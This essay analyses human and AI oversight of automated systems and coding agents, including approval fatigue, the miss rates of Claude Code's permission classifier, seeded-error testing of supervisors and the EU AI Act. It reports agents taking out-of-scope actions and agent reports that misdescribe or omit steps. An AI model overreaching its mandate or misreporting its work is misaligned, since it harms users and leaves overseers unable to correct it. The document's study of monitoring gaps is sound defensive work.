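The objection is strongest for emergency blocks. If a stranger seems to be using a driver's account, the platform has good reason to block the account within seconds, and requiring a human to decide first could let the stranger pick up passengers in the meantime. A platform can keep reviewers on duty around the clock, but they would be under pressure to approve blocks as fast as the software proposes them.

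Permanent closures are different, because the platform can block the account while somebody investigates. The delay then mainly hurts the driver, who can't earn until the review ends, so the reviewer needs to be quick as well as careful.

Suppose a team spends half an hour on each of 1,000 proposed account closures. That takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. If the team saves 50 innocent drivers from dismissal, it spends ten hours per driver saved, which seems a reasonable use of time to protect somebody's livelihood. If it approves every closure, the review achieves nothing and makes innocent drivers wait longer for the same result. Whether strict review is worthwhile depends heavily on how often reviewers save an innocent driver, which no regulator's definition requires a company to measure.

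Some evidence suggests that there are mistakes for reviewers to catch. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch cite the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own reports and can't show how many of these mistakes a reviewer would have caught beforehand. Some workers may have been cleared only because they supplied information the platform didn't have. If so, talking to the driver before closing the account would do more good than having a second employee sign off on the same file.

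## AI agents that ask for approval and supervisors who use AI

Reviewing was the main job of Uber's team in Kraków, but the person who oversees an AI agent is usually the user who gave it a task and wants to do something else while it works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read and change files and run commands on a user's computer. In its original default mode, it shows the user a proposed change or command and waits for permission before going ahead, which puts the user in the loop.

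### How approval becomes a habit

A long task can produce hundreds of approval requests, most of them harmless. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

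Even careful reading may not help, because a request often shows a command but not what it will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little information (some reports involved both).

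In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of requests for individual actions. Anthropic suspects that users approve actions reflexively. But most of the commands were probably safe, and people may reject a plan simply because they would do the job differently.

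An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what.

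People can do better when the requests are fewer and clearer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these and let the rest through, even though they read plain descriptions instead of commands, made only 18 decisions, and met a questionable action every few minutes at most.

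### Claude Code's automatic mode

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by handing most approvals to another model. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. For riskier actions, a classifier reviews the user's messages and the agent's proposed command. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't sway it toward a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

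The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking, and the second checks flagged actions more carefully. In Anthropic's March tests, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also let through more of the real overreaching actions, 17% instead of 6.6%.

The miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Actions | Share let through |
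|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions from Anthropic staff's real sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Actions outside the limits of a maintenance task | 24 | 54% |

The last row comes from a study outside Anthropic, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gave three coding agents 128 tasks such as deleting old files and restarting services. The permission checker in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 80% of out-of-scope actions, and the one in OpenAI's Codex approved 93%.

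Most of these mistakes happened because the checkers hadn't been told the limits on what the agent could do. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key allowed it to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't mention this limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read, so a human with the same information might have approved them too. When the researchers stated the limits, the three checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably improve the results.

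Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

The case for the classifier is strong for obviously dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the testers' experiment, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic reports that serious unintended harm appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatic ones. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison covers only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, and users chose their own mode.

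### What changes when a model approves

On 14 August 2026, automatic mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions. In October, Anthropic announced that the mode would also become the default in most Claude apps.

The user is no longer in the loop for any action the classifier allows. A user who watches the screen is on the loop and may be fast enough to stop a mistake. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, when nobody may be watching, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. That review can catch a bad code change but can't recover a deleted database.

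Reviewing the finished work is also hard. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, found that participants were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

The change affects responsibility too. Under manual approval, the log records that the user clicked "allow", which makes the user a convenient moral crumple zone even if the command was unreadable. Under automatic mode, the log should record that Anthropic's classifier approved an action by Anthropic's agent, which is a more accurate account of who decided. But a company whose programmers use the mode can no longer say that a person approves each risky action. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

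Users may now contribute most by setting limits before the agent starts work. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents that received explicit limits proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, but the researchers wrote those limits from the answer key. When Yan asked ordinary users to set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and blocked less overreach overall than people who had set no rules.

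### Whether agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests. Users also get less practice doing the work themselves. A feedback loop could form if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train new models on them. Tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, so training would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

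There is good evidence that attention declines, including from Anthropic's testers. The evidence for lost skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, developers who feel distant from the code they review, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether someone can spot a bad command. A study by Balepur and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues cite, is more relevant. Students who used coding agents did better on the initial task but understood the code less well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* offers only a thought experiment, in which a lawyer reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and loses the sense of what is missing from them.

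Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

- Friction: users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- Better decisions: the agent asks only when it needs human judgment, and presents related changes together.
- Monitoring: the organisation tracks review times and override rates, and uses seeded errors.
- Training: users regularly do the task without AI.
- Scheduling: supervisors take breaks and rotate between tasks.
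- Roles: the supervisor is competent and doesn't benefit from approving.

They acknowledge that users may dislike friction and that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by saying that a search engine only returns results, while an agent takes actions. A programmer working alone can't use the last remedy, because the only supervisor is also the person who wants the task finished.

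Automatic mode fits the second remedy, since it saves the user's attention for fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly argues that sending more requests to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than sending fewer. But a user who rarely sees requests gets little practice at judging them.

### Why supervisors need AI help

Supervisors can't review everything themselves without AI help. In one public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions, agents made 355,942 tool calls, or about 61 per session. Some work is also beyond the supervisor's skill or patience. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals. One said of an AI's finding that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code to find this out".

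AI can help a human supervisor by filtering which cases they see, summarising those cases, flagging faults or recommending a verdict. A single tool may do several of these, and each can hide a different kind of error.

### Filtering: errors in cases nobody sees

When an AI refers only the cases it is unsure about to people, they can't catch the errors it makes with confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI fact-checker and paid human raters judge 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority human verdict for the other 280. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

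So the filter helped. But the same figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, and that about 125 of them, more than half, were in sentences it was confident about and would never have reached a human.

Filtering works less well when the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from over 420 people on 1,886 questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. Sending uncertain cases to people raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, too little for the study to detect reliably. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

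Suppose a company's AI handles 100,000 cases, 1,000 of them wrongly, and a filter forwards 2% to a human supervisor:

| | Wrong outputs | Caught by the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 forwarded cases | 600 | 540 (90%) |
| 98,000 other cases | 400 | 0 |
| All 100,000 cases | 1,000 | 540 (54%) |

The company could truthfully report that its supervisor catches 90% of the errors in the cases reviewed. But the whole arrangement catches only 54% of all errors, and a perfect supervisor would raise that only to 60%.

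To find the lower figure, people have to check cases that the filter didn't forward. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about four errors, so a precise estimate needs a much larger or better-designed sample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having AI rate every case and people rate a sample in which each case's chance of selection is known. People would rate more of the kinds of case where the AI's ratings predict human ratings poorly.

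People can still make bad decisions when the filter works well. In another arm of Yan's experiment, a model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

### Summaries: errors in what is left out

Supervisors who read only a summary may not learn about the step that went wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of those 5,851 sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of the omission is sensible, since supervisors don't need a list of every file the agent opened. But the reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction than in other sessions. Reports also tended to resemble the agent's plan more closely when the agent had departed from it.

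A summary can be wrong as well as incomplete. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. One asked it to order a pizza with two side dishes and believed a log that showed three items added to the cart, when the agent had added only two. The researchers later tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, again with 12 people. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

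### Flags: errors the AI doesn't look for

An AI that flags faults directs the supervisor's attention to the kinds of fault it can recognise. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to the instruction files that guide coding agents. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns that experts judged valid. The best AI reviewer raised 3.9% of them, and all three together raised 6.9%. AI comments tended to be about formatting and broken references, while people more often noticed that something was missing. The test didn't count valid faults that only the AI found, so it can't show whether people or AI reviewed better overall. But a supervisor who checked only the lines the AI flagged would have missed most of what people noticed.

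A supervisor who sees only an AI reviewer's "pass" can also miss a defect that the reviewer named. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model, at its high-effort setting, accepted 28 faulty code changes, though its reviews of 16 of them named the defect.

### Recommended verdicts: errors the supervisor adopts

When an AI recommends a verdict, supervisors can end up adopting it instead of judging for themselves. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of helping human raters judge sentences their AI was unsure about. Without help, raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict reached 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right, without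 lowering it when the AI was wrong.

With this evidence-only help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. As the pool of raters gained experience, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the full analysis with verdict and confidence then made them less accurate. The raters' improvement also qualifies Mitchell and colleagues' argument, because these supervisors got better at checking when the job required them to investigate.

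### What to disclose about AI help

"Reviewed by a human" could describe any of these arrangements. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know at least four things:

- Which model helps the supervisor, and whether it filters, summarises, flags or recommends.
- Whether that model shares a developer with the one it checks.
- What share of cases a person sees, how the system selects them, and whether anyone samples the rest.
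- Whether the supervisor records a judgment before seeing the AI's advice.

All three coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested used a checker from the agent's own developer, and in Qwen Code the agent and the checker were the same model. Such models may share blind spots, and the developer has a commercial reason to avoid interrupting its agent. Using another developer's model doesn't guarantee independence, however. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), four models from three families reviewed five small functions with planted bugs. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, partly because some bugs broke a convention that the code didn't mention.

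The share of cases a person reviews is hard to interpret alone because it doesn't show how many errors the filter forwards. Reviewing 2% of cases may be enough if the filter forwards nearly every error, but even 50% may be too little if it misses many of them. A deployer should therefore publish the share alongside an estimate of the errors in the cases nobody reviewed.

Recording the supervisor's judgment before they see the AI's advice takes extra time and is impractical for an agent that makes a request every few seconds. For a medical image or an insurance claim, it would show how often the advice changed the supervisor's mind. If the right answer later became known, the deployer could also count how many of those changes were mistakes.

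## Testing whether supervisors catch errors

An organisation can measure how often a supervisor catches errors by planting known errors, without waiting for the right answers to emerge. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for decades. A screener's job resembles that of a person checking a reliable AI, since both review many harmless cases and have to stop the rare dangerous one.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

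Airports call the method threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe how it works:

1. The software picks a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat.
2. It merges that image with the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, adjusting the colour and brightness so that the two look like one picture.
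3. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, and the system records the answer.
4. The screener gets feedback. Anyone who spots the threat learns immediately that it was fictional.
5. The system calculates each screener's hit rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

Screeners usually score well, with hit rates of about 80–90% in earlier studies and 88% at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. It is harder to tell whether the practice helps screeners find real weapons, because so few turn up.

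Laboratory evidence suggests that planting targets can help people find the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search screens of letters for a rare T or O. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised the share of other targets they found from 68% to 76%, without more false alarms. Students seem to have improved because they came to expect targets more often, rather than because of the feedback. But when all the planted targets were the same letter, students got no better at finding the other letter.

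Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier team tried seven remedies for missed targets, including making people answer more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planting test cases worked no better than having two people read each scan.

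### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Real weapons are far rarer than that. In *Statement of Peter Neffenger* (2015), Neffenger told the US Senate that American screeners had found just over 2,200 guns in nearly two billion bags in a year, or about one in 900,000.

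People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something. This is usually sensible, since an apparent sighting of something rare is probably a mistake, but it is a bad habit in someone looking for bombs or tumours.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same pattern in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Each case went to one radiologist. The added cases raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in an announced session, they missed 12% on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six readers.

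Rarity was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists knew that the announced session was an experiment. But they did worse with what seemed to be real patients, when one would expect them to try harder. A company that tests its AI supervisors for an afternoon on a set of outputs, half of them wrong, will probably overestimate how well they catch errors in ordinary work.

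Some of these misses may be easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people missed fewer targets when they could correct their previous answer, which suggests that some had pressed "nothing there" too quickly. Letting supervisors withdraw an approval within a few seconds of giving it would be a simple way to try this with AI.

### The undercover tests of 2015

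A high score on projected images doesn't show that the whole checkpoint works. In *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (ABC News, 2015), Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Government officials confirmed the figure, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015).

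The official results are secret, but Roth (2015), the inspector general whose office ran the tests, gave the Senate a partial account in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*. Auditors without special training had carried out the tests at eight airports. News reports had described "red teams" at dozens of airports, so the leaked figure may be wrong in some details or may cover other tests. Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across every airport.

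Roth's auditors tested the entire checkpoint and found failures in the technology, the procedures and the people. The miss rate of 67 in 70 therefore applies to the whole checkpoint, not to the screeners alone. If a body scanner fails to raise an alarm, the officer beside it may have no reason to search the passenger.

Neffenger, who then ran the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), said that officers had repeatedly shown in annual evaluations that they could do the job. He thought retraining them would not be enough, because the agency had judged its managers and staff largely on short queues, which pushed them to clear passengers quickly. The problem seems to have persisted. *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* (Smith, 2017) reported that members of Congress called the results of another undercover investigation "disturbing" two years later.

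An insurer or hospital could use undercover tests too. For example, a tester could submit a fictional claim that deserves payment and see whether it gets paid. Unlike planting errors in the human's queue, this would reveal errors in cases that a filter never forwards to the human.

### Oversight as signal detection

In a 2024 paper, Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker proposed treating oversight as a signal detection problem. A supervisor's hit rate, the share of errors they catch, depends on both their sensitivity and their response bias. Sensitivity is how well they can distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones, and response bias is how readily they report an error when unsure. Signal detection theory measures the two separately.

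The standard formulas use both the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing, and a positive c means the person is reluctant to reject outputs. The formulas assume that the evidence for correct and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width.

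Supervisors A and B below are the pair from the first section who had the same override rate, and C and D are new.

| Supervisor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 4.7% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| C | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| D | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

B can barely tell correct decisions from incorrect ones and needs training or better information. D is as good as C at telling them apart but objects less often. If D's employer demands a written report for every override, dropping that requirement might raise D's hit rate, though it would probably raise false alarms too.

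Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the approach to unfair outputs, but testers cannot score a supervisor on catching them until somebody chooses a standard of fairness.

### Checklists and measured performance

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways of showing that a company meets a legal duty of oversight. The first is a checklist, which requires no measurement. The auditor confirms, for example, that there is a stop button and that somebody has told the supervisor about automation bias. The second is an empirical test, in which supervisors work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

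Checklists are cheap, but a company can pass one even if its supervisors catch no errors. Empirical tests measure whether supervisors catch errors, but they require people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace. A company may also have to repeat the tests when its software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a test when checklist results are unclear.

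That trigger would miss some of the worst cases. Cigna's PxDx reviewers were qualified doctors with the authority to approve a claim, so they might have produced a very clear checklist. It would be better to require a test wherever a missed error could do serious harm.

Gaube and colleagues set a more demanding standard, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under this standard, supervisors must correct errors successfully as well as catch them. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest comparing a system's performance with and without oversight. They also plan software to make oversight easier to test.

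### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran such a test with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, and published it in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that the researchers said was 96% accurate.

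The researchers had scripted the advice. It was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also the share of its errors they caught, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

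Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

Half the physicians had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Many researchers recommend this, and Mitchell and colleagues include it among their remedies for overseers of AI agents. Here it didn't help overall, and in the last block this group did worse than those who saw the AI's answer first (52% against 65%). The group's unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the physicians mistakenly doubted themselves rather than the AI.

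Recording a first answer is still useful. Without it, the researchers couldn't have shown that bad advice made physicians perform worse than they had unaided.

The experiment has clear limits. The AI's performance collapsed much faster than most systems' would, the blocks always came in the same order, and the physicians had no patient to examine. The mismatched pictures may also have confused the physicians in the last block. But physicians on real wards also face fatigue and time pressure, so the results may not be too pessimistic.

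The physicians also had difficulty noticing the decline, because they had only ten cases to judge from and nobody told them the right answers. A hospital that tracks thousands of cases can detect a system's deterioration much more easily. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, in which a doctor corrects an individual report. A hospital needs both, and shouldn't expect the doctor on duty to provide systemic oversight.

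Other evidence is more hopeful. Fact-checkers in a study by Jain and colleagues improved with experience, and at first they benefited from seeing the AI's evidence without its verdict. Supervisors' performance depends on the task and the help they get, so each deployer needs its own test.

The commentator Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, draws a similar lesson from the trial. Neely wants executives to test their reviewers with planted errors and to set limits beyond which the AI must hand the decision to a person. Neely says a company without such evidence does "not have a human in the loop". By Baum and Laux's definition it may well have one, but it can't show that the person catches errors.

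### What 40 seeded errors can show

Suppose a company plants 40 known errors among a supervisor's ordinary cases over several weeks, and the supervisor catches 30. The measured hit rate is 75%, but another 40 errors would probably give a slightly different result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of about 60% to 86% for the supervisor's underlying hit rate. If the company requires 80%, this test can't show whether the supervisor meets it.

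More errors narrow the range:

| Seeded errors | Caught | Hit rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 53–89% |
| 40 | 30 | 75% | 60–86% |
| 160 | 120 | 75% | 68–81% |
| 640 | 480 | 75% | 72–78% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval around a supervisor's catch rate takes about four times as many test errors. Even a supervisor who caught all 40 errors in a test might be missing as many as 9% of similar errors.

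If each supervisor gets one seeded error per working day, one supervisor would need two months to see 40 errors and about two and a half years to see 640. A team of 16 would see 640 in two months, so a company can measure a team's average much sooner than it can rank the members. If one member catches 34 of 40 errors and another catches 30, the difference could easily be luck.

These ranges account only for chance. If 35 of the 40 errors are misspelled names, the result mainly shows how well the supervisor catches misspelled names. It's better to report results separately for each kind of error, even though this widens the ranges.

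The company must report the false-alarm rate too. Suppose the 40 errors were among 1,000 cases and the supervisor also rejected 48 of the 960 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. If only 1% of the AI's ordinary outputs are wrong, then in 1,000 of them the supervisor will catch seven or eight of the ten errors and reject about 50 correct outputs. If the outputs are yes-or-no decisions and a rejection reverses them, the number of wrong decisions rises from ten to about 52. A second person who checks each rejection could prevent most of the added errors.

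Threat image projection can't measure a false-alarm rate by itself, because every projected image contains a threat. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a separate test in which 124 screeners inspected 128 bags, half of them harmless, which measures both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. But because half the bags contain a threat, such a test probably overstates how many threats the same screeners would catch at work. A company could instead have experts check a random sample of the ordinary outputs that the supervisor saw, and count how many correct ones the supervisor had rejected.

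### Problems with planted errors

Planted errors can look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images and found that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario. A gun might appear to cut through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse, an implausible hiding place. These problems were much more common for loose items in trays (65%) than for threats inside bags (8%).

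The best source of realistic AI errors is the system's own past mistakes. But a company that uses only mistakes its supervisors caught will make the test too easy. Evans and colleagues avoided this by including mammograms that a radiologist had passed as normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight.

Supervisors may also learn to recognise the tests, and then look for signs of a test instead of an error. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. The researchers had given each case a fictitious name, date of birth and medical record, and each radiologist saw only about one a month. A company can copy this by sending planted errors through the same software as real cases, keeping them infrequent, and asking supervisors afterwards which ones they had recognised as tests. The testing should also continue indefinitely, because if supervisors are more alert when they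 expect planted errors, a score from a one-off test won't reflect how they work once it is over.

A more serious worry is that a seeded error might take effect and hurt someone. A fictional gun exists only on the screen, so it can't hurt anyone. Evans and colleagues blocked their cases from official interpretation, and told a radiologist that a case was planted only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. An AI deployer needs a similar barrier, so that a seeded prescription never reaches a pharmacy even if the supervisor approves it. If no reliable barrier is possible, as with a moving car, the deployer can test supervisors with recordings or a simulation. Seeded cases also take time from real ones, which is another reason to use only a few.

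Workers have reason to dislike secret tests, which are a form of surveillance, and a manager could use a low score to blame a supervisor for an impossible workload. The TSA's experience suggests that when scores are low, managers should look first at queues, targets and equipment. Supervisors should know that testing takes place, even if they don't know which cases are planted, and all 14 radiologists had agreed to take part on those terms. After its failures, the TSA began discussing test results with staff on the same day, which makes a test more useful to the people who take it. No company should discipline anyone based on a test of 40 seeded errors, because the range is so wide. Airports have a stronger case for retraining individuals, because one missed bomb can kill hundreds of people.

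A company can test supervisors only with errors it has thought to plant, and supervisors may then concentrate on those. The students in Becker and colleagues' study got better only at finding the kind of target the researchers had planted. Players of an airport-screening game likewise found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the rarest, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

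Random audits can find some of these faults, because the auditor doesn't have to predict them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes law professor Nicholson Price's proposal to spot-check medical AI on random samples over time. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price also called for monitoring how well the human and the AI perform together. Random audits need large samples when errors are rare, so a deployer should also study complaints, appeals and accidents, which can reveal a new kind of fault much sooner. The deployer can then add that fault to the errors it seeds.

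## What disclosure rules require about human oversight

A deployer can plant errors among its supervisors' cases to estimate how many they catch, but none of the rules in this section requires it to run such a test or disclose the result.

The most detailed of these rules are in the EU AI Act. Its articles on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring and managing workers, credit scoring and policing, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many arrangements described in earlier sections fall outside these categories. The Act excludes purely military systems, and vehicles mostly follow their own legislation. Customer-service chatbots and coding agents usually aren't high-risk, though Article 50(1) still requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

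### Who learns what under the AI Act

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system and has loan officers review its scores. The European Commission publishes the amended Act article by article, and *Article 14* sets out what the system's developer must build. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the loan officers to:

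- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

These requirements cover what the officers must be able to do. The developer doesn't have to show that officers with these abilities catch wrong scores, and an officer can be fully aware of automation bias and still give in to it.

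Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified" it, so the second person can't just copy the first. But EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably the main uses.

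The developer explains all this to the bank in its instructions. According to the Commission's summary of *Article 13*, the instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the human oversight measures. An unofficial copy of *Article 13* includes any technical help with interpreting the outputs among these measures. For most Annex III systems, the developer must also put the instructions in a public EU database. However, the accuracy figure describes only the software. The developer doesn't have to find out whether decisions are better or worse after the loan officers have reviewed the scores.

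*Article 26* requires the bank itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The bank must tell loan applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, but it doesn't have to say whether a loan officer looked at their score. It must also report serious incidents to regulators. Before using such a system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

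Article 26 leaves the bank free to organise the work, so it doesn't specify the overseer's job title, a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says "who exactly the person is". A law that named a job title would suit few workplaces, but a limit on caseloads would be easier to write.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess, before they first use a system, how it could harm people's fundamental rights. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The bank would have to describe how it will carry out the oversight measures in the developer's instructions, and send the results to its regulator. Unlike a public authority, it wouldn't have to publish a summary in the EU database. Because the bank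 does the assessment before it uses the system, it can describe its plan for oversight but not how well the loan officers carry it out.

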